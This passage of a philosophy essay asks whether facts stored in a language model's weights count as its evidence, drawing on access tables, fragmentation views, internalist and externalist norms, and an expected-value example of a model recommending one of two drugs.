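Hal's case also doesn't show that an agent possesses facts it can't recall when asked. It supports counting the fact about Oasis as possessed when a user asks where they first played, because the model answers that question reliably. A closer human parallel to the model's failure would be a man who can always say where Monique lives but can't say which of his relatives lives in Nashville. On Perrine's weaker version, it's unclear whether he possesses the fact. Directing his attention to the claim that Monique lives in Nashville already supplies her name, but if we only ask who lives there, nothing comes to mind.

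### Facts with nothing to support them

Perrine thinks even the weaker version fails. In his example, an expert birdwatcher, Emmett, sees a male goldfinch in mountains where goldfinches aren't known to live, then returns to camp and takes a nap. He still knows he saw a goldfinch, but the experience is over, and Perrine doubts that anything else in Emmett's mind supports the belief. If nothing does, evidentialists who accept the weaker version must deny that he knows it. The wide rule doesn't help them, because it can't add support that Emmett hasn't stored.

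McCain responds to a similar case by saying that the sleeper is disposed to recollect the fact as something known. Perrine replies that a disposition to represent the world is not a representation, just as a disposition to yell is not a sound, so the disposition can't be evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidentialism similarly states that the ability to identify complicated shapes can provide a person with evidence but is not itself evidence.

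The model may be more like Emmett than Hal, since it has probably kept no record of where it learned about Oasis. But Emmett's case is about what supports a stored belief. When a model is deciding whether to buy a ticket about the band's two brothers, the question is whether the stored fact can support something else. An evidentialist could accept Perrine's verdict on Emmett and still use the weaker version to answer that question.

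Perrine's point about dispositions is a bigger problem for stored facts, because a model that stores the fact about Oasis is only disposed to produce it. If dispositions can't be evidence, the fact isn't evidence until the model retrieves it. But Perrine allows that beliefs people aren't thinking of can be evidence. If Frise is right that people store fragments and reconstruct the rest, many of those beliefs may also be dispositions. The argument would then rule out much of what people know as evidence, along with what models store.

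### How much does GPT-5 have?

Calderon and colleagues tested what GPT-5 encodes and recalls, and their results let us estimate how much of the benchmark GPT-5 has as evidence under each rule. In the table, GPT-5 stores a fact if it passed the encoding test for it, and is disposed to recall the fact if it usually answered the relevant questions correctly. Direct questions follow the order of the Wikipedia text, so "Where did Oasis first play?" is direct and "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" is reversed. Each approximate figure is the share of facts GPT-5 stores multiplied by the share of those it recalls.

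| Rule | Facts it has without thinking | Facts it has with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, while it answers a question about one fact | At most that fact, or 0.05% | That fact and any others it retrieves |
| Moderate, for questions in both directions | 61.6% | 83.1% |
| Moderate, for direct questions only | About 79% | About 90% |
| Moderate, for reversed questions only | About 71% | About 89% |
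| Wide | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Most of the disagreement between the moderate and wide rules disappears if the model can think before answering. Among stored facts, thinking raises recall by 12 percentage points for direct questions and 19 for reversed ones, which narrows the gap between them from about 9 points to 2.

The figures with thinking include every stored fact that GPT-5 recalled with thinking on or off. They slightly overstate what it recalls with thinking on, because thinking turns some right answers into wrong ones. The word "disposed" is also vague. When Calderon and colleagues tried thresholds other than half of the graded answers, the exact shares changed, but the strongest models stored nearly all the facts even at a threshold of 0.99. At every threshold, more than 10% of the facts were recalled only with thinking.

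GPT-5 ordinarily thinks before it answers, but the researchers could turn this off. Under the moderate rule, more than a fifth of the facts then stop counting as evidence. That seems odd, because we wouldn't say that a quiz contestant loses evidence when the host gives her only two seconds to answer. Still, facts that take her a minute to recall are irrelevant to what she could have used in those two seconds. So it may be better to state the conditions under which a fact is available than to look for one rule about possession.

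### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, build such conditions into their description of an agent. They begin with the computer hackers of the early 1980s, who prized phone books sorted by number. These books contained the same listings as ordinary ones, but a hacker could use them to find out at once whose number he had, instead of looking through hundreds of pages.

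Memory can have the same limitation. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. But when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he says that he knows but can't come up with the name. If we say that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we would expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, neither.

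Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an access table. Each row lists an elicitation condition, which is a choice situation the agent might face, and the information immediately available to the agent in that situation. Their use of "information" includes false content. The table below is a hypothetical access table for a model and the fact about Oasis.

| Elicitation condition | Information available in that condition |
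|---|---|
| The model completes "Oasis played their first gig at" | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| A user asks where Oasis first played | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| A user asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk | Nothing about Oasis |
| A user asks the same question and offers four bands to choose from | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| A researcher applies a probe while the model processes the reversed question with "Oasis" as a candidate answer | The researcher can tell that "Oasis" is a better answer than the other candidates |

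If having the fact means having it available for use, we can say whether the model has it only under a specified condition. The wide rule roughly corresponds to counting information that appears in any row, and the moderate rule to counting only what appears in the row for the question at hand.

We would still need the information in an access table if we said that the model acquires a belief about Oasis only when it retrieves the fact. Elga and Rayo consider the same proposal for Jack. Its proponents must still explain why one question produces the belief so easily and the other does not, which requires saying what Jack can recall under which conditions, and this is what an access table records.

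Elga and Rayo deny that an agent believes whatever appears in at least one row of its table. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't would equally describe a witness with the opposite pattern. They think it is appropriate to attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. The model's table predicts three kinds of correct answer, so the model arguably believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk.

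Access tables suit neural networks because they don't require information to be explicitly represented in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with online book buyers, some of whom care only about quick delivery and don't mind whether the seller takes a copy from a warehouse or prints one on demand. The tables are also neutral about the agent's internal mechanism, so we can use them to compare Jack with a model even if their memories work very differently.

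### How many rows?

Elga and Rayo recommend giving an access table enough rows to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but few enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with a separate row for every possible prompt would only list the model's responses and explain nothing, while one with too few rows would make false predictions.

Calderon and colleagues found that wording made no significant difference, so differently worded versions of a question can share a row. Direct and reversed questions need separate rows, because the difference between them remained even when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people with people and places with places. For models trained to think, each question also needs one row with thinking and one without.

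Critics could still doubt that access tables are explanatory. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz agrees that some failures are due to lack of access rather than ignorance. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves may know how every piece can move and still not put this information together. But he thinks the broader problem is how an agent that stores information in many formats retrieves it in the format a task requires. Retrieval may fail because the information is too hard to convert or because the store is poorly indexed.

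That could be what happens with the Boardwalk, if the weights work like a lookup table indexed by band. An access table records the failure without explaining it. Elga and Rayo accept this limitation because they leave mechanisms to cognitive science. But researchers need either the mechanism or a reliable pattern to predict whether an untested prompt would retrieve the fact. Schwarz warns that there may be no simple pattern at this level of description. The evidence for single facts is more encouraging, because recall depends on direction and fame but hardly at all on wording.

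### Too much logic in each row

Access tables belong to a family of views that treat the mind as fragmented. These views go back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, and hold that a person can have several separate bodies of information, or fragments, that guide behaviour in different situations. Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If these beliefs were in different fragments, he could have acted on each without noticing the conflict.

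Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that agents are still far too logical within each fragment. Fragmentation theorists usually represent the information in a fragment by a set of possible worlds, or complete and consistent ways things could be. Suppose that "it rains" and "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" are true in every world in the set, and that the fragment also includes the rule for drawing conclusions from such sentences. Then "the match will be cancelled" is true in every world too. The same reasoning applies to each further conclusion, so an agent that has the premises and the rules in one fragment also has everything that follows from them, even if no human could work it out.

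Elga and Rayo developed their approach partly to avoid this result. They want to describe agents who can draw obvious conclusions but miss remote ones. A defender could split the mind so finely that the premises and the rule never appear in the same fragment, but could not then explain how people make easy inferences. A defender could also say that a conclusion is available only if it is salient to the agent. Bjerring and Tang reply that some conclusions only recombine sentences that are already salient, and it is hard to see why these conclusions would not be salient too.

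This objection hardly affects the recall of single facts. The claims "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk hosted Oasis's first gig" are true in the same possible worlds, so the direct and reversed rows must differ in access, not content. But the objection matters when a model has to reason from what it recalls. A row that contained the rules of arithmetic would also contain the answer to every long calculation, yet models sometimes get long calculations wrong.

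Elga and Rayo's 2019 chapter allows the rows to contain more finely distinguished claims instead of sets of worlds, so someone could list the fact about Oasis in a row without also listing everything that follows from it. This would mean giving up the approach Elga and Rayo prefer, which they think also solves the problem of agents that seem to know every logical truth. Schwarz also objects that fragmentation is "a crude simplification" because people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

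### Whose access does a probe reveal?

The probe's row in the table doesn't strictly fit Elga and Rayo's definition. They define an elicitation condition as a choice situation for the agent, but the model doesn't choose anything when a researcher reads its activations. The researcher learns something about the right answer, but that doesn't mean the model can use the information.

Elga and Rayo discuss a patient with visual agnosia who can't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it. When someone asks her to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Her access table therefore has a row in which the angle is available. Suppose instead that she couldn't put the card into the slot either, but a neurologist could work out the angle from a scan of her brain. The neurologist would then have access to the angle, but the patient couldn't use it in any situation.

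Researchers could find out which of these a probe's result resembles by altering the activations that the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change. For example, they could make the activations favour another band and then ask the multiple-choice question. If the model stopped choosing Oasis, this would be evidence that it normally used the information to choose, and the multiple-choice row would already describe that access. If no answer or action ever changed, the probe's row would describe only the researcher's access.

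Researchers could also connect the probe to the model's output, so that the system gave the answer the probe ranked highest. The combined system would have access to the fact when a user asked about the Boardwalk and the candidates included Oasis. That wouldn't show that the original model had access, just as a device that announced the angle from the patient's scans wouldn't show that she could report it before. The original model might still store the fact, which is enough under the wide rule. But a fact that only a probe can reveal isn't available to the model in any situation, so it wouldn't appear in the model's own access table.

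## Which body of evidence should a model's decisions be judged by?

An access table lists what a model can use under each condition, but anyone judging one of the model's decisions has to choose which of that information to judge it by. A similar problem arises with people. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without prompt treatment. After carefully considering the evidence, she concludes that one treatment will cure him and the other will kill him, but her evidence is misleading and the reverse is true. In one sense she ought to give the treatment that would in fact cure him, and in another the one that her evidence supports.

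Derek Parfit named these senses. According to *Not knowing everything that matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he calls an act wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true. A doctor who follows her misleading evidence acts wrongly only in the fact-relative sense.

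When the evidence leaves the outcome uncertain, the evidence-relative "ought" favours the option with the highest expected value given that evidence, even if the agent knows it is not the best. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, mentions Frank Jackson's example of a doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. Two of her drugs would each cure one disease and kill a patient who had the other, while a third offers a small benefit at low risk. She ought to give the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would do more good.

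### Two drugs and a stored fact

Suppose a doctor asks a model which of two drugs to recommend for a patient who already takes another medicine. Drug A is worth +10 if it is safe with that medicine and −100 if the two interact. Drug B is worth +6 for certain. The model's weights encode that there is no interaction, but the model fails to retrieve this when it answers the doctor's question. Given only what the model can retrieve, the chance of an interaction is 0.2.

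| Drug | Expected value on what the model can retrieve | Expected value if the stored fact is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −12 | +10 |
| B | +6 | +6 |

Drug A is better whenever the chance of an interaction is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. The model should therefore recommend B if its evidence includes only what it can retrieve, and A if its evidence also includes the stored fact.

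An access internalist who counts a fact as evidence only if it comes to mind in response to the question will favour B. E=K, the view that evidence is knowledge, makes A the right recommendation if the model knows there is no interaction. Some internalists could agree, because they count as evidence any fact the model would retrieve by thinking. If the stored information were false, E=K would exclude it from the model's evidence. The view that everything stored is evidence would still favour A, which would then result in −100.

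### Can the model follow the rule?

Internalists object that the model can't follow a rule that requires it to recommend drug A. It can output the words "drug A", but the absence of an interaction can't be its reason for doing so. On the evidence available to it, recommending A carries a one-in-five chance of seriously harming the patient.

Srinivasan's *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege* (2015) collects several versions of this argument. Jackson says the fact that an action would have the best results can't by itself guide an agent, because a guide must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. James Pryor, explaining what internalists want, says that a person can use a rule for forming beliefs in certain circumstances only if they can tell whether those circumstances hold.

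Michael Huemer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a related principle that if everything relevant seems the same to someone in two cases, she can't be rationally required to believe something in one case and not in the other. Suppose two models have the same activations when the doctor asks about the drugs, but only one stores the fact that there is no interaction. If the stored fact counts as evidence, one model should recommend A and the other B, although nothing in either computation reflects the difference. A version of Huemer's principle for actions would require both models to make the same recommendation.

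### Rules that sometimes fail to guide

Srinivasan replies that every rule sometimes fails to guide the agent. She relies on Williamson's argument that agents can't always tell whether a condition holds, even when the condition is a state of their own minds. Any rule that applies under some condition will therefore sometimes apply when the agent can't tell that it does. This is true of both "recommend the drug that is best on your accessible evidence" and "recommend the drug that is best on everything you know".

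She also thinks we ordinarily expect less of a guide. One of her examples is a Passover rule to set one more place at the table than there will be guests. The rule is useful even though a guest might not turn up. Under another rule, everyone with a ticket in a fair lottery must buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. Ticket holders can't know what this rule requires of them, but they can know that they will probably comply by not buying the car.

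Aiming for probable compliance would be a mistake in the drug example. Suppose the rule is to recommend whichever drug will actually be best. The model will probably comply if it recommends A, because A has a 0.8 chance of being safe, but A's expected value is −12. To guide the model well, a rule has to account for how bad each mistake would be, and the model can only weigh those mistakes using probabilities available to it.

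Externalists can accept this as advice and still deny that B is the right recommendation. In another of Srinivasan's examples, Fred ought to give to whichever of two charities is more effective. He researches them thoroughly, but his evidence is misleading and he gives to the wrong one. She says he has violated the rule through bad luck and isn't to blame. An externalist could similarly say that the model was wrong to recommend B but had an excuse, because it couldn't retrieve the relevant fact.

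Williamson gives a general account of such excuses. A primary norm might be to keep one's promises. The secondary norm is then to be the sort of person who keeps them, and the tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do. On his view, a belief that satisfies the primary norm is justified, while one that satisfies only the tertiary norm is excused but not justified. Dykstra's *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* objects that Williamson's argument depends on stating the tertiary norm loosely. Williamson's examples are beliefs that seem unjustified but satisfy the tertiary norm, and Dykstra argues that they don't satisfy a more careful version of it. A model that generally responded well to its evidence would recommend B here. If Dykstra's objection holds, we need some other reason to think that this recommendation is excusable but not right.

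Excuses also matter mainly because they protect people from blame, and blaming a language model probably doesn't make sense. Developers might still learn something from an excuse, for example that they should improve the model's recall rather than the way it weighs risks.

Bradley defends internalism against Srinivasan's argument. He accepts that if people are only sometimes in a state of mind, no single rule about that state can always guide them. But he thinks internalists don't need such a rule, because every situation could still have some rule that guides the agent in it. In the same way, every mountain could have a climber who reached its summit even if no one has climbed them all. Someone who can't tell whether she is cold may be able to tell that she isn't hot, and can follow a rule about not being hot.

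Bradley then combines these rules into one "Uber-norm", which pairs each possible body of accessible evidence with what the agent ought to do. The agent doesn't have to know which body of evidence is hers, as long as she responds to it, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state. Under this norm the model should recommend B, because its accessible evidence doesn't include the fact that there is no interaction.

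However, Bradley's idea of guidance could cover some facts that a model can't state. He describes someone who can only say that a pointer is between 52 and 54, but reaches straight for 53 when she tries to grab it. He thinks she has implicit knowledge that is connected closely enough with her behaviour to guide her. If a stored fact reliably led a model to recommend safe combinations of drugs, the model could be in a similar position even if it couldn't state the fact. In the drug example, the stored fact has no such effect. Bradley isn't convinced that access internalism is true, and argues only that this objection doesn't refute it.

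An internalist could also say that rules about accessible evidence guide agents more often than other rules, even if they sometimes fail. Srinivasan answers that this is largely an empirical question, citing the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that people often know their surroundings better than their own minds. The same may be true of language models. The rule "Recommend A only if the database in your context window lists no interaction" could be easier for a model to follow than a rule about its own confidence, because models often report their confidence inaccurately.

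### Taking what is known as given

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, gives externalists a more direct argument for recommending A. He defends a principle he calls Knowledge Allows Exclusion, under which someone who knows that a possibility isn't actual may leave it out when comparing options. If the model knows there is no interaction, it may ignore the outcome of −100, which makes A worth 10 and B worth 6.

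Weatherson's main argument concerns two ice cream trucks on a beach with five evenly spaced locations. Customers are spread evenly along the beach and go to the nearest truck. Wherever the other truck is, a truck sells more one place in from an end than at that end, so a rational owner never chooses an end. If each owner knows that the other is rational, each can ignore the possibility that the other will choose an end. The middle location is then better than either of its neighbours, whichever of the three remaining locations the other owner chooses. Weatherson thinks that the owners reason well, and that their reasoning depends on being allowed to exclude what they know won't happen.

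But the owners use what they know. An owner who knew that his rival was rational, but didn't think of it, couldn't use it to rule anything out. Weatherson distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is rational, from a deliberation procedure, which an agent can use to decide. The reasoning in his example is meant to serve as both. When a model fails to retrieve a fact that rules out an interaction, an assessor can still use that fact, but the model can't use it when deliberating. The example therefore gives little support to the claim that the model ought to recommend A.

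Weatherson's view also makes knowledge depend on what the agent is trying to find out or decide. In one example, Anisa has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She then plays a game in which she chooses a red or a blue sentence and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. The red sentence says that two plus two is four, and the blue one gives the date of the battle. If she could take the date as given, choosing blue would be at least as good as choosing red. Weatherson thinks choosing blue would be irrational, so he concludes that she doesn't know the date while she is playing, although she knew it before.

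A model could similarly know that two medicines don't interact when it answers a quiz question, but not when a doctor asks and a mistake would mean a loss of 100. Weatherson rejects E=K but holds that all evidence is known, so on both his view and E=K, the stored fact would no longer be evidence when the doctor asked. Whether the model loses this knowledge depends on how well supported the fact is. Having a stake in the outcome doesn't remove all knowledge, since people can use what they know to make important decisions.

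Knowledge also gives only limited protection from criticism. Weatherson says that someone who reasons from a known premise can't be criticized on the grounds that the premise might be false. They can still be criticized on other grounds, for example that the premise is irrelevant or doesn't support the conclusion. A model that recommended A without retrieving the stored fact wouldn't have even this protection, because it wouldn't have used the fact as a premise.

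### Is it worth thinking first?

Weatherson lists ten ways a table of options and outcomes can misrepresent a decision, and one is leaving out an option. The table for the two drugs leaves out the option of thinking before recommending one.

Before the model thinks, it can't tell whether it would retrieve the fact that the medicines interact or the fact that they don't. If it were certain to retrieve the right one, it would recommend A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, for an expected value of

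(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 6) = 9.2

Suppose instead that thinking retrieves the fact only half the time, and that failing to retrieve it tells the model nothing. The expected value of thinking, before costs, is then

(0.5 × 9.2) + (0.5 × 6) = 7.6

This is 1.6 more than recommending B immediately, so thinking is worthwhile if the delay and extra computation subtract less than 1.6. A success rate of one half is realistic for some facts, since the models trained to think in Calderon and colleagues' experiments recovered about half of them.

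Thinking can also produce wrong answers. Suppose it gives an answer half the time, and 5% of those answers are wrong, at the same rate whether or not there is an interaction. The expected value when it gives an answer falls from 9.2 to 7.98, and the overall benefit of thinking falls from 1.6 to about 1. If more than about 13% of the answers were wrong, the model should recommend B whatever answer it reached, so thinking would have no benefit.

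Failing to retrieve anything can be informative too. Medical texts may be more likely to warn about an interaction than to mention that there isn't one. Suppose thinking would retrieve 90% of real interactions but never the absence of one. If the model thinks and finds nothing, the chance of an interaction falls from 0.2 to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

This is below the threshold of 3.6%, so the model should recommend A without having retrieved the stored fact. But it can reason this way only if it has information about how often it recalls interactions, which its developers would probably have to supply.

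### Choosing what to attend to

If the stored fact is already evidence, it is hard to explain why thinking would be worthwhile. Drug A is then worth 10 from the start, and thinking only lowers that value. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a similar problem in standard decision theory. Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb explodes, and the answer is on a note beside him. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. But standard theory treats agents as certain of every logical truth, so it implies that Watson already has the answer and would gain nothing from the note.

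An externalist could reply by comparing thinking with what the model will do if it doesn't think, which is recommend B, worth 6. If it thinks, it will recommend A half the time, so an assessor who includes the stored fact will value thinking at (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 6) = 8. This explains why thinking is worthwhile, but the two standards still disagree when the act of thinking subtracts between 1.6 and 2 from that value. If it subtracts 1.8, for example, the model should think if the stored fact is evidence, but not if its evidence includes only what it can retrieve.

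Elga and Rayo's solution is to give each row of an access table its own set of probabilities. Under their Fragmented Choice Rule, an agent should maximise expected value using the probabilities for the choice condition it is in. When the doctor asks which drug to recommend, the model's probability of an interaction is 0.2, so it should recommend B. If the doctor asked directly whether the medicines interact, and this retrieved the stored fact, the probability would be close to 0 and the model should then recommend A.

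On this approach, the model may know that there is no interaction and still rationally recommend B. Elga and Rayo treat belief and knowledge as features of the whole table, so a low probability in one row doesn't show that an agent lacks a belief. We could therefore agree with an externalist about what the model knows and with an internalist about which drug it should recommend. A defender of E=K can't accept this combination if all of the model's evidence bears on every choice.

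Elga and Rayo also treat what an agent attends to next as a choice. In another of their examples, someone offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a very complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this immediately. He can accept the bet, decline it, or examine part of the sentence first. Examining a part he hasn't considered is rational if, on his current probabilities, it has the highest expected value. We can likewise judge the model's choice to think about the patient's other medicine by the probabilities it has before it does so. Elga and Rayo's account of how thinking changes an agent's probabilities covers logical information, so we would need to extend it to facts that a model recalls from its weights.

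Deciding whether to think can itself take thought, which could lead to a regress. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this and say that at some point an agent must simply choose. They also say that the theorist calculates the expected values, so Watson doesn't have to. A model's developers could do these calculations in advance and, for example, train the model to think whenever a question involves a combination of drugs.

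### One standard or two?

An assessor could judge the recommendation by what the model could retrieve, and separately judge the system by how well it uses what it stores. By these standards, recommending B was a good choice, but the system performed poorly because its failure to retrieve the stored fact made the result 4 points worse than it could have been.

One reason to use two standards is that each failure needs a different remedy. A model that recommends A despite a 0.2 chance of an interaction needs to weigh risks better. A model that recommends B because it can't retrieve a fact may need more computation before it answers, or training that improves its recall.

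Judging only by stored facts could also reward reckless choices. Suppose a model must recommend drug A or drug B to each of five patients, one of whom takes a medicine that interacts with A. The model stores the truth about each patient but retrieves none of it. If the assessor counts how often the model recommends the drug that its stored facts favour, always recommending A scores four out of five and always recommending B scores one. But always recommending A has a total value of −60, compared with +30 for always recommending B. Penalising each error in proportion to its harm would correct this, and might also lead the model to retrieve more.

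Srinivasan raises a problem for the similar practice of pairing a criterion of rightness with a separate decision procedure. Philosophers often add the procedure because agents can't always follow the criterion, but agents can't always follow the procedure either. If that were the only reason to add a second standard, it would also be a reason to add a third. An assessor can avoid this problem by giving a different reason for the second standard, such as wanting to know whether to change how the model weighs risks or how it retrieves facts.

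Two standards may also be too lenient. The less a model can retrieve, the less evidence its choices have to take into account, so a model with very poor recall could get a perfect score for its choices by always taking the cautious option. A hospital choosing between models would care more about how patients fared under each one, and it could compare those outcomes without deciding what evidence either model had.

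It can also be unclear whether the model's choice or the system is at fault. If developers turned thinking off, the model couldn't have chosen to think, and the system is at fault for the lost value. If the model could have thought for a penalty of 0.5 but answered immediately, it chose poorly even by the internalist's standard, because thinking was worth 1.6 more than immediately recommending B. An assessor who uses two standards should therefore judge the decision to stop thinking as well as the final recommendation.
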